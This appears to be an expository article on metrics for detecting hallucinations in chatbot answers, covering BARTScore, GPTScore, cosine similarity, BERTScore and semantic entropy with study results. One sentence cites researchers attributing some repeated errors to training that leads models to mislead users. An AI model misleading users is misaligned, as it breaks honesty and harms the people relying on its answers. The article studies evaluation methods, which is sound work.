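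Judge models can also favor probable wording. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that judges based on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B overrated high-probability sentences and underrated low-probability ones, compared with human ratings. So if G-Eval and BARTScore both give an oddly worded answer a low score, the cause may be its wording rather than a factual error.

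### The factuality tests of 2021

Yuan and colleagues tested how well BARTScore detects factual errors in three sets of news summaries. The summaries came from models much older than today's chatbots, so these tests are now mainly of historical interest.

Rank19 contains 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. The result is the share of pairs in which the correct sentence gets the better score. QAGS-CNN and QAGS-XSUM contain 235 and 239 summaries from two news datasets, and people rated the summaries for factual accuracy. The result for these is the Pearson correlation between the metric's scores and the human ratings, which measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line.

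| Score | Rank19, accuracy | QAGS-CNN, correlation | QAGS-XSUM, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore, no fine-tuning | 0.684 | 0.661 | 0.009 |
| Fine-tuned on summaries | 0.836 | 0.735 | 0.184 |
| Fine-tuned on summaries and paraphrases | 0.788 | 0.680 | 0.074 |
| Fine-tuned on summaries, with prompts | 0.796 | 0.719 | 0.094 |
| BERTScore | 0.713 | 0.576 | 0.024 |
| Human baseline | 0.839 | – | – |

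On Rank19, the summary version came within about one pair of the human baseline. But the task was easy for this kind of score, which only had to choose between two single sentences. This left little room for dilution and required no threshold. QAGS-CNN was also favourable because its summaries came from the dataset used for fine-tuning.

On QAGS-XSUM, the same version did better than the other scores in the comparison, but its correlation of 0.184 is too weak for checking individual summaries. A BART model wrote those summaries, so the bias that He and colleagues found may have contributed. The paraphrase version did worse on all three sets, which Yuan and colleagues consider reasonable because a summary is not a paraphrase of the whole document.

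A recent rerun by Lai and colleagues produced similar results. BARTScore scored 0.796, 0.714 and 0.227 on the three sets, and G-Eval with GPT-4 scored 0.700, 0.613 and 0.208. BARTScore was higher on all three, although GPT-4 is now an old judge model. After fine-tuning, the team's own method, *DiffScore*, matched or exceeded BARTScore on each set. DiffScore hides parts of the answer and measures how well a model can restore them from the words on both sides. BART can use only the earlier words of the answer, so it scores the first tokens with little context.

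### GPTScore and larger models

*GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to 19 models with 80 million to 175 billion parameters. GPTScore also adds up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens, but its prompt describes the task and the quality being measured. When scoring fluency, for example, GPTScore uses a prompt with an instruction to write a fluent and grammatical summary of the article. The score is the probability the model assigns to the existing summary as the continuation, whereas a G-Eval judge gives the summary a grade.

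Larger models and instructions helped somewhat. On SummEval, the set of news summaries also used to test G-Eval, BARTScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.358 with human ratings of how consistent each summary was with its article after fine-tuning on summaries, and 0.370 after further fine-tuning on paraphrases. GPTScore reached 0.451 with a GPT-3 model of 6.7 billion parameters and still reached 0.380 with the smallest model, which has 80 million.

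The gap was much wider on conversations, which are closer to chatbot use. Fu and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of whole dialogues for qualities such as coherence and depth. The two fine-tuned versions of BARTScore had average correlations of −0.085 and −0.140, so they tended to give slightly higher scores to dialogues that people rated lower. The best GPT-3 model reached 0.543. A later GPT-3 model of the same size, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, reached 0.135.

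Srey and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. The AUROC of their corrected score fell from 0.736 with base models to 0.652 with instruction-tuned models that received the statements in a chat format. Training a language model to be a chatbot may therefore make its probabilities less useful for this purpose, so replacing BART with the newest chatbot would not necessarily improve the score. GPTScore also needs the probability of every token in a text that the evaluator supplies, while G-Eval needs only the probabilities of a few possible grades.

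### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use BARTScore and GPTScore, but often as baselines or as general measures of similarity. *ErrEval* (2026) includes both among its baselines for evaluating generated questions. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) lists a correlation of 0.31 for GPTScore on consistency in SummEval, between two G-Eval results of 0.29 and 0.39. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) uses BARTScore to measure how closely invented accident reports resemble real ones, so a high score there indicates that a report is realistic, not that it is true.

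*Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT* (2025) applies BARTScore to the answers of a chip-design assistant. It uses the paraphrase version with four prompts, and rescales the result because raw log probabilities are hard to interpret. For precision, it divides the score of the reference given itself by the score of the answer given the reference. If these were −0.5 and −2.0, the result would be 0.25. The paper gives the range as 0 to 1, but the result would exceed 1 if BART scored the answer higher than the reference. Rescaling does not remove the dilution, because both scores are averages over tokens.

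## How cosine similarity compares an answer with another text

A sentence encoder turns the answer and the other text into separate embeddings, and cosine similarity measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. BARTScore instead computes the probability of one text given the other.

### From a text to a vector

Today's sentence encoders derive from Sentence-BERT, which Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych introduced in 2019. It builds on BERT, a language model that produces a vector for each token, taking the surrounding tokens into account. Sentence-BERT normally averages these vectors into one vector for the whole text, a step called pooling. Because it encodes each text separately, an evaluator can embed a reference answer once and compare its vector with those of thousands of chatbot answers.

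Current encoders keep this design but pool differently. Some use the vector of a special first token. Others start from a large language model such as Qwen3 and use the vector of the last token, which reflects everything before it. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) preferred the last token because averaging may dilute a small factual change. Adeola's encoder produces 320 numbers per text, while OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large produces 3,072. Encoders also have a maximum input length (1,024 tokens for Adeola's), so they may ignore the end of a long source.

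The formula multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the vectors:

cosine(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both vectors have a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Replacing (3, 4) with (6, 8) doesn't change the cosine, because it depends only on the vectors' directions. Cosines can range from −1 to 1, but scores fall in different parts of that range depending on the encoder. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) found that a cosine of 0.8 matched an average human similarity rating of 0.76 with one encoder and 0.19 with another.

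### Four texts to compare an answer with

The meaning of a high cosine depends on the second text:

| Second text | What a high value suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | the answer resembles the correct one | a wrong date or name in a similar sentence |
| Source | the answer stays on the source's subject | a claim that the source contradicts |
| Question | the answer is on topic | almost any false claim |
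| Sampled answers | the model answers consistently | an error that the model repeats |

The most direct check is to compare the answer with a reference answer. LlamaIndex, a package for building AI applications, includes an evaluator that by default accepts an answer as correct if the cosine similarity between the two is at least 0.8. This can reject correct answers when the reference is short, because a full sentence about the Eiffel Tower may not be very similar to the bare reference "1889" even if it gives the right date.

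A source often consists of several documents. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, uses the highest cosine similarity between the answer and any one of them. This score reflects shared subject matter more than faithfulness. On 1,600 news summaries, Adeola found that the cosine similarity between article and summary had a Spearman correlation of 0.41 with experts' ratings of relevance, but only 0.21 with their ratings of consistency.

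*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of comparing answers with a question: "Who owns over 15% of the company?" In one candidate answer, an investor holds a 20% stake, and in the other, a 5% stake. Both answers are on topic, and only the number shows which is right.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) averages the cosine similarity between the original answer and each of several new answers to the same prompt, then rescales the average to between 0 and 1. The method needs no reference answer or source text but, like semantic entropy, it misses errors that the model repeats across its answers.

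### BERTScore, the token-level version

BERTScore skips the pooling step and keeps one vector per token. It matches each token to its closest counterpart in the other text:

- Precision is the average, over the answer's tokens, of each token's highest cosine with any token in the reference.
- Recall is the average, over the reference's tokens, of each token's highest cosine with any token in the answer.
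- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the reference is "opened 1889" and the answer is "opened 1889 Haussmann", with each word counting as one token. If the two shared words match at 0.95 and "Haussmann" at only 0.50, precision is (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.80. Recall is 0.95, because the answer contains both reference words, and F1 is 0.87. As with BARTScore, added content lowers precision whether it is true or false.

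Matching tokens one by one can miss an error in which two names are swapped, because each name still has a close match in the other text. Very common words can also distort the score. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosines between BERT's token vectors understate how similar frequent words are, compared with human judgments.

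### Why false answers can lie close to true ones

Most encoders learn from pairs of matching texts, such as paraphrases. Contrastive training adjusts the encoder's vectors so that a text has a higher cosine with its match than with other texts. Those other texts are often about different topics, so the encoder can usually identify the match by topic alone. Deng and colleagues think details such as numbers get lost because training rewards similarity between whole sentences or paragraphs.

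The human ratings used to test encoders also depend mainly on topic. On the usual scale, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, two texts on different topics get 0, while two that are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information still get 0.6. Cao (2025) points out in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that the scale does not treat negation separately.

Reversing a sentence's meaning often takes one word, while restating it faithfully may replace nearly all of them. In the test texts from *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), natural reversals had a word overlap with the original of about 0.72 (shared words as a proportion of all the distinct words in the two texts), compared with about 0.06 for faithful full rewrites. A score that responds strongly to wording will therefore tend to favour the reversal over the faithful rewrite.

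### Tests on negation, numbers and names

Cao's negation example starts from the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People rated the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent, at 0.96. One encoder gave the paraphrase a cosine of 0.82 with the original and a negated version 0.94. Eight of the nine encoders in the example scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the other scored them equally. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) has a similar example with a long sentence, where changing "may be" to "may very well be" gave a cosine of 0.96 and negating the sentence gave 0.98.

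However, single examples exaggerate the problem. Across a dataset, Cao found that sentences were more similar to their close paraphrases (rated 0.8 or higher) than to their negations in 77% of cases. For looser paraphrases (rated 0.6 to 0.8), the negation was more similar about half the time.

Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, tested 29 encoders on several kinds of change. They altered the meaning of a sentence and counted how often the altered version scored at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase did:

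| Change | Altered sentence at least as close |
|---|---|
| A word replaced by its opposite | 31% |
| Negation | 29% |
| Roles swapped, as in "the tiger bites the snake" | 21% |
| A detail removed | 10% |
| A word replaced by a broader term | 9% |

Encoders therefore usually pass this test but fail too often to check facts reliably. They also did worse when the true paraphrases shared fewer words with the original.

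Adeola's test produced a far higher failure rate. Each of its 8,327 texts had two variants, a near-copy with one fact or logical relation altered and a faithful rewrite in another style. An 80-million-parameter encoder placed the altered copy closer to the original than the rewrite in 99.58% of cases. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.99 for the altered copies and 0.83 for the rewrites. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which explains part of the gap, but even in the quarter of cases where the rewrite added the least length, the altered copies scored 0.12 higher on average.

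Adeola then trained the encoder to score the rewrites higher. It did so in 29% of cases, up from 0.42%, but the correlation between its scores and experts' consistency ratings for summaries fell from 0.21 to 0.02. This was because the retrained encoder counted missing facts as differences, and a summary leaves out most of its source.

Deng and colleagues tested how well 13 encoders handle numbers, using questions like the one about the 15% stake. On average, the encoders put the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those built on large language models reached 56%. Accuracy was highest for decimals such as 0.8, at 62%, and at chance for four-digit whole numbers. Years also have four digits, but these results don't settle how well an encoder would detect that 1887 in an answer differs from 1889 in the reference. The test left out dates, and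 it required the encoder to work out which number met a condition, which is harder than detecting a difference.

Cosine similarity can stay high when two names in a sentence are swapped. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (2026) swaps the names in a sentence reporting that Renzo Furlan beat Thomas Johansson in a tennis final. The two versions have a BERTScore of 0.98 and cosines of 0.94 with the encoder MiniLM and 0.99 with the encoder Sentence-T5. On a set of sentence pairs chosen because word overlap is misleading, the encoders' AUROCs for telling paraphrases from non-paraphrases were 0.64 and 0.67. They were higher on two sets of ordinary sentence pairs, at 0.75 and 0.82 on one and 0.89 and 0.93 on the other.

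These weaknesses matter when software acts on the score. Frias audited a safety check that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and flags it if the cosine similarity is below 0.60. The check caught none of 56 edits that changed the meaning. One edit turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The threshold was clearly too low, since every edit scored at least 0.83, but even the best threshold for these texts did little better than guessing. In the same audit, LlamaIndex's evaluator, at its default threshold of 0.8, accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder.

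Some encoders do detect reversals. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had the same word overlap, the best two of nine encoder set-ups reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. Each condition had only ten pairs, labelled by one annotator, so the exact figures are uncertain. Cao also improved the encoders without retraining them, by giving more weight to the parts of the vector that respond to negation. The vectors therefore seem to contain information about reversals, but differences in wording and topic usually outweigh it.

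### Whether cosine values are arbitrary

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows mathematically that in some models the cosine between two embeddings depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

Their proof concerns matrix factorisation, a simple method used in many recommendation systems. The model learns a vector for each user and each film. To predict how much a user will like a film, it multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the products. For example, if a user has the vector (1, 1) and two films have (1, 2) and (−1, 2), the predictions are 3 and 1. The cosine similarity between the two films is 0.6.

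Doubling the first number in every film's vector and halving it in every user's changes the user to (0.5, 1) and the films to (2, 2) and (−2, 2). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the films is now 0. With a factor of 4 instead of 2, it would be −0.6. A training objective that depends only on the products of the user and film vectors rates all these versions equally. An objective that penalises large user and film vectors separately determines the cosines uniquely, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether those values are the best measure of similarity.

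They expect similar or worse problems in deep neural networks, which include sentence encoders, but did not prove or test this. Their suggested remedies include training the model on cosine similarity itself and normalising the data before or during training.

Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem disappears if training keeps every vector at length 1, because rescaling one coordinate would change those lengths. Bouhsine says models from the widely used sentence-transformers library meet this condition, but accepts the warning for recommendation systems trained on unnormalised products and for any model whose vectors are normalised only after training.

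Bouhsine's paper and the one by Steck and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest, since both blame the training and not the cosine formula. Bouhsine's argument is persuasive for sentence encoders. Adeola's training objective, for example, uses the cosine directly, so rescaling the vectors would change the result that the training optimises. The values are also unlikely to be arbitrary in practice, because Tacheny found that six encoders ranked sentence pairs much as people did, with Spearman correlations of 0.81 to 0.86. But a high cosine isn't evidence of truth, even with normalised vectors, because the training pairs still determine which texts end up close together.

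### Tests on errors that models wrote

Altered sentences may not resemble a chatbot's own mistakes, so Sinha also tested answers that language models had written. The detector averaged three scores: the cosine between answer and source, a token-level similarity, and the verdict of an entailment model, which decides whether one text implies another. Sinha set the threshold for each dataset to catch about 95% of hallucinations, then counted how many faithful answers the detector flagged by mistake:

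| Dataset | Hallucinated answers | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | correct answers moved to the wrong question | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | answers, summaries and data descriptions by six models | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval | wrong answers by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The detector worked perfectly when the wrong answer belonged to another question. Cosine similarity is best suited to catching this kind of error because the answer and the source are about different things. On RAGTruth, the detector was only slightly better than flagging 95% of all answers at random. The WikiBio figure is based on very few biographies without hallucinations, since 92% contained them.

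Sinha reports results for cosine similarity by itself only on HaluEval, where it also flagged every faithful answer. The few answers it did not flag were therefore all hallucinations. A larger encoder from OpenAI did no better. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, flagged 7% of the faithful answers but caught only 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that embeddings set to catch the same share of hallucinations would still flag about 78% of faithful answers.

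Comparing answers with reference answers instead of sources may not help much. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* tested BERTScore on short answers to questions about films. BERTScore's AUROC was 0.64 for answers by Llama 2 7B and 0.49, about chance, for answers by Qwen2.5 7B. The labels were based on word overlap with the same reference answers, which should have raised BERTScore's AUROC.

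Sinha argues that embedding-based detection gets harder as chatbots improve. In a manual check of 30 examples from each dataset, 73% of GPT-3's hallucinations contained invented facts that were not in the source, while 87% of ChatGPT's were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences. Sinha's explanation fits the results, but the datasets also differ in task, which may account for some of the difference. None of the models is newer than 2023, so the results don't show whether current chatbots' hallucinations are even closer to their sources.

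## How semantic entropy measures disagreement among repeated answers

Semantic entropy applies to a question and is computed from several answers to it, while the other three scores usually apply to a single answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method, and Farquhar and colleagues refined it in 2024.

### From sampled answers to a number

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of possibilities. It is zero when one possibility has all the probability and highest when all are equally likely. Entropy over exact wordings would be misleading, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France generates "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over these three wordings is 0.94. If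 the first two count as one meaning with a probability of 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.33.

The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers, often ten, and record the probability of each.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together only if an entailment model decides that each implies the other.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy of the totals.

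semantic entropy = −[P(C₁) × log P(C₁) + … + P(Cₖ) × log P(Cₖ)]

Here C₁ to Cₖ are the groups, and P(C) is a group's share of the total probability. The entailment model receives the question along with each answer, because "Paris" alone is not a statement and so implies nothing. The software takes the answers one at a time, compares each with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, and only nine if they all mean the same thing.

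When a model does not return token probabilities, the evaluator can use a version that only counts answers. Farquhar and colleagues call it discrete semantic entropy. Each group's probability is then its share of the samples. If ten answers to the Eiffel Tower question split into five for "1889", three for "1887" and two for "1900", the calculation is:

−(0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

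The unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm. *HalluScan* (2026) also divides the result by the logarithm of the number of samples, so that the score runs from 0 to 1:

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy (nats) | Divided by ln 10 |
|---|---|---|
| all "1889" | 0 | 0 |
| all "1887" | 0 | 0 |
| nine "1889", one "1887" | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| five "1889", three "1887", two "1900" | 1.03 | 0.45 |
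| ten different years | 2.30 | 1 |

Published values are not always comparable. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) uses base-2 logarithms, which turn 1.03 into 1.49. Normalising removes that difference but makes the score depend on the number of samples. The same 50–30–20 split among 20 answers would score 0.34 instead of 0.45.

Token probabilities also affect the result. Suppose the ten answers are all worded differently, and their average probability per token is 0.8 for answers that give 1889, 0.6 for 1887 and 0.5 for 1900. Adding the probabilities within each group gives totals of 4.0, 1.8 and 1.0. Dividing each total by the sum of all three gives shares of 59%, 26% and 15%, and the entropy is 0.95.

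The formula has changed since 2023. Kuhn and colleagues averaged −log P over the groups, so a rare meaning counted as much as a common one. With the shares in the table, their formula would give 1.17 for the three-way split and 1.20 for the nearly unanimous answers, wrongly ranking the latter as more uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by weighting each group by its probability. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) still give the older formula in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, so studies that report semantic entropy may not have computed the same quantity.

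### One score for every answer to a question

In the table, a set of ten correct answers and a set of ten wrong ones both score 0, because semantic entropy measures only whether the answers agree with one another.

All of a model's answers to a question share one semantic entropy score, so the score cannot show which answer is better. An evaluator also cannot reuse it for another chatbot, whose answers may vary more or less. In their tests, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the score from ten answers sampled at temperature 1, but checked the accuracy of a separate answer sampled at temperature 0.1.

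One fair way to test semantic entropy is to label questions instead of answers. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) counts a question as safe only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers match the reference. That label fits the score better, but a user learns less from it about the one answer on the screen.

### The 2023 and 2024 experiments

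Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a now outdated family of language models. With the largest version (30 billion parameters), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. On TriviaQA, the ten sampled answers contained an average of 3.9 different meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the meanings alone had an AUROC of 0.79, so most of the method's ability to detect wrong answers on that dataset came from grouping the samples by meaning.

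The 2024 study tested each of six models on five datasets, using 400 questions from each dataset. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and school arithmetic. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, so these results are also mainly of historical interest. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. GPT-3.5 grouped the answers, and GPT-4 decided whether the tested answer matched the reference.

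Semantic entropy's average AUROC of 0.790 also beat two methods other than entropy over wordings. One, which lists the sampled alternatives and then asks the model whether its own answer is true, reached 0.698. The other, a classifier trained on the model's internal state, reached 0.687 and did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, and its average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The count-only version did about as well as the full one and can be used with the many newer models that don't expose their token probabilities.

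Farquhar and colleagues counted every kind of wrong answer when they tested semantic entropy, including consistent errors that it cannot detect. They therefore regard the results as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations, the arbitrary errors it targets.

For longer texts, they checked one claim at a time. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage, and then split the biographies into 150 claims. The researchers found 45 of these to be false. Each claim went through the following steps:

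1. A language model writes six questions that the claim could answer.
2. GPT-4 gives three new answers to each question.
3. The software computes the semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim.
4. The claim's score is the average over the six questions.

Including the original claim makes the score depend on that claim, unlike in the basic method. If the three new answers agree with each other but not with the claim, the split is 3 to 1 and the entropy is 0.56 instead of 0. An error that GPT-4 made only once can therefore raise the score.

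This method had a higher AUROC than two ways of asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was true. The test was small, though, and the method took a lot of computation, with 18 new answers per claim, or almost 130 per biography. Most of its errors came from questions that didn't address the main point of the claim.

### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently. Farquhar and colleagues attribute such errors to misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and training that leads models to mislead users. The more often models repeat their errors, the more this limit matters.

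In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra samples for each wrong answer and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. If that trend continues, self-consistent errors will make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

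Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The second range is low almost by definition, because errors chosen for their consistency have an entropy near zero, while some correct answers vary. In an ordinary test, the overall AUROC depends on the share of each kind of error. If the AUROC were 0.90 for inconsistent errors and 0.45 for self-consistent ones, the overall figure would be about 0.81 if a fifth of the errors were self-consistent and 0.63 if three fifths were.

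Estimates of that share differ widely, partly because studies define repetition or certainty differently:

- For Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Li, Dai and Li found that about 12% of hallucinations came with ten identical outputs. This is a strict test, since the wording had to match as well as the meaning.
- *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* looked at questions that a model had repeatedly answered correctly. It then changed the prompt, for example by having a child ask for help with a school project. Between 10% and 40% of the resulting hallucinations were on the "certain" side of a threshold, and semantic entropy was one of three measures of certainty.
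- A follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, put the range at 9–43%. It counted any answer that differed from the dataset's answer as a hallucination, so some of these may have been acceptable alternatives.
- Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested seven datasets with models including GPT-5.4. The share of hallucinated questions whose samples all fell into one group ranged from 39% for ambiguous trivia questions to 99% for summaries of financial texts.

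The last range probably overstates how often models repeat an error, because Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings instead of by entailment. Two summaries that differ in one figure can easily exceed a similarity threshold of 0.90. For GPT-5.4's financial summaries, ordinary semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49, while a version that used the similarities without grouping reached 0.75, so the samples must have contained differences that the grouping discarded.

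Common misconceptions are especially hard to detect with semantic entropy. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that people often get wrong. The average entropy was 0.115 for incorrect answers and 0.060 for correct ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. The study used five samples per question, which gives a different answer fewer chances to appear than a larger number of samples would.

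Other errors occur even though the model gives the right answer a substantial probability. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine Qwen and Llama models at the token where they commit to an answer. In 16–47% of hallucinated outputs, the correct answer had a probability of at least 0.2 at that token. If ten samples at temperature 1 all reached the same point, the chance that none took the correct option would be at most 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so semantic entropy should be able to flag many of these errors.

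Repeated errors are easier to find with a second model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on a second model's internal state as it processed the first model's answer. Adding this to a classifier for the first model raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

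Li, Dai and Li instead fine-tuned the chatbot to vary its answers more. The training examples were correct answers worded in different ways, but the fine-tuned models also varied more in meaning when they were wrong. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy's AUROC rose from 0.732 to 0.839. Ordinary fine-tuning alone raised it to 0.803, so the added diversity accounts for only part of the gain. The method also changes the model being tested, so it cannot be used to evaluate a chatbot as it is.

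### When the grouping fails

Semantic entropy depends on the entailment model to identify which answers differ in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues checked the model's classifications against 300 hand-labelled examples and found that they were 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% accurate on CoQA. Those answers were short, and longer ones are harder to classify because they can give different details without contradicting each other.

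Two answers must entail each other to share a group, so correct answers that differ in detail can count as disagreement. "It opened in 1889, two years after building began" implies "It opened in 1889", but not the reverse, so the two should go into separate groups. Ten correct answers that each added a different true detail could reach the maximum entropy of 2.30. In a real case described by Farquhar and colleagues, Llama 2 gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service as "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others, and the method flagged the answer as a confabulation.

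The rule for the biographies was looser. Two answers counted as equivalent if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. This would put the two Eiffel Tower answers in one group. But it could also hide an invented detail, since "It opened in 1889 and was designed by Haussmann" implies "It opened in 1889".

Similarity thresholds involve the same choice. A low threshold groups contradictory answers together and misses hallucinations, while a high one separates paraphrases and produces false positives. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* based its threshold of 0.75 on judgments by native speakers, while Pawar and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset, between 0.80 and 0.95.

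For a long answer, a single entropy score also combines the uncertainty of many claims. If nine claims are the same in every sample and the tenth varies, the answers may all count as different, and the score does not show which claim varied. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends splitting long answers into single facts and computing the entropy for each. In its example, four of five responses confirm that a bank's profit rose and one contradicts it, so the entropy for that fact is 0.50.

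Even if the answers were grouped perfectly, disagreement would not always indicate an error. One of the ambiguous questions used by Pawar and colleagues is how many jurors sit in a criminal trial. The dataset lists 6, 7, 12 and 15 as correct, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives all four has high entropy but no wrong answers. Semantic entropy combines this kind of uncertainty, which comes from the question, with uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. A variant meant to isolate missing knowledge did no better on the ambiguous questions with GPT-5.4, with an AUROC of 0.615 compared with 0.623 for semantic entropy.

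Sampling settings also affect the disagreement. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at a temperature of 0.5, since lower temperatures gave too little variety and higher ones made the answers less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such settings. An evaluator should still keep the temperature fixed when comparing questions, because raising it can increase the entropy even when the model itself has not changed.

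### Cheaper versions

Generating five to ten extra answers multiplies the computation for each question by roughly five to ten. Grouping the answers adds little more, because the entailment model can be much smaller than the chatbot.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a classifier, called a probe, so that they don't have to sample repeated answers for each new question. The probe's input is a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. To train the probe, the researchers sampled ten answers per question, computed the semantic entropy and labelled each question "high" or "low". Training requires no reference answers. Once trained, the probe predicts the label from the hidden state of a single run, and it can do so from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

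On new kinds of questions, semantic entropy probes predicted errors better than probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. They did not match full sampling, and they require access to hidden states, which providers of closed models generally do not offer. Because they are trained to predict semantic entropy, they are probably also weak at detecting errors that a model repeats.

In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) check for hallucinations using only one extra answer. They ask the question again with an opening such as "I am not sure but it could be" or "It must be" and check whether the answer changes. With an old GPT-3 model, 83–90% of correct answers stayed the same, but so did 33–48% of wrong ones.

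### Graded similarity and combined scores

Several newer methods avoid a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing. Von Neumann entropy, one of the measures tested by Pawar and colleagues, uses a table of the similarities between all pairs of answers. It divides the table by the number of answers and computes the entropy of the resulting eigenvalues, which reflect how spread out the answers are. For two answers with a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and the entropy is 0.20. Grouping the answers by a similarity threshold would instead give an entropy of 0 if the threshold were 0.85 and 0.69 if it were 0.95.

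With GPT-5.4, this graded version did better than ordinary semantic entropy on six of the seven datasets and tied on the seventh. It did not have this advantage with every model. On the financial summaries, its AUROC was 0.75 with GPT-5.4 but only 0.47 with GPT-4.1-mini.

*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) changes the sampling instead, steering the model towards answers with different meanings, which could reveal alternatives that ten ordinary samples miss. The paper also criticises the original method for lacking a proper theoretical basis and derives semantic entropy from the standard treatment of uncertainty in classification.

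CoCoA, another method in the comparison by Pawar and colleagues, scores each answer separately. It multiplies the model's uncertainty about an answer's wording by the answer's average dissimilarity to the samples. If different years counted as completely dissimilar in the 5–3–2 example, the average would be 0.5 for "1889", 0.7 for "1887" and 0.8 for "1900". The method could then rank the three answers, although real embeddings would place the years much closer together.

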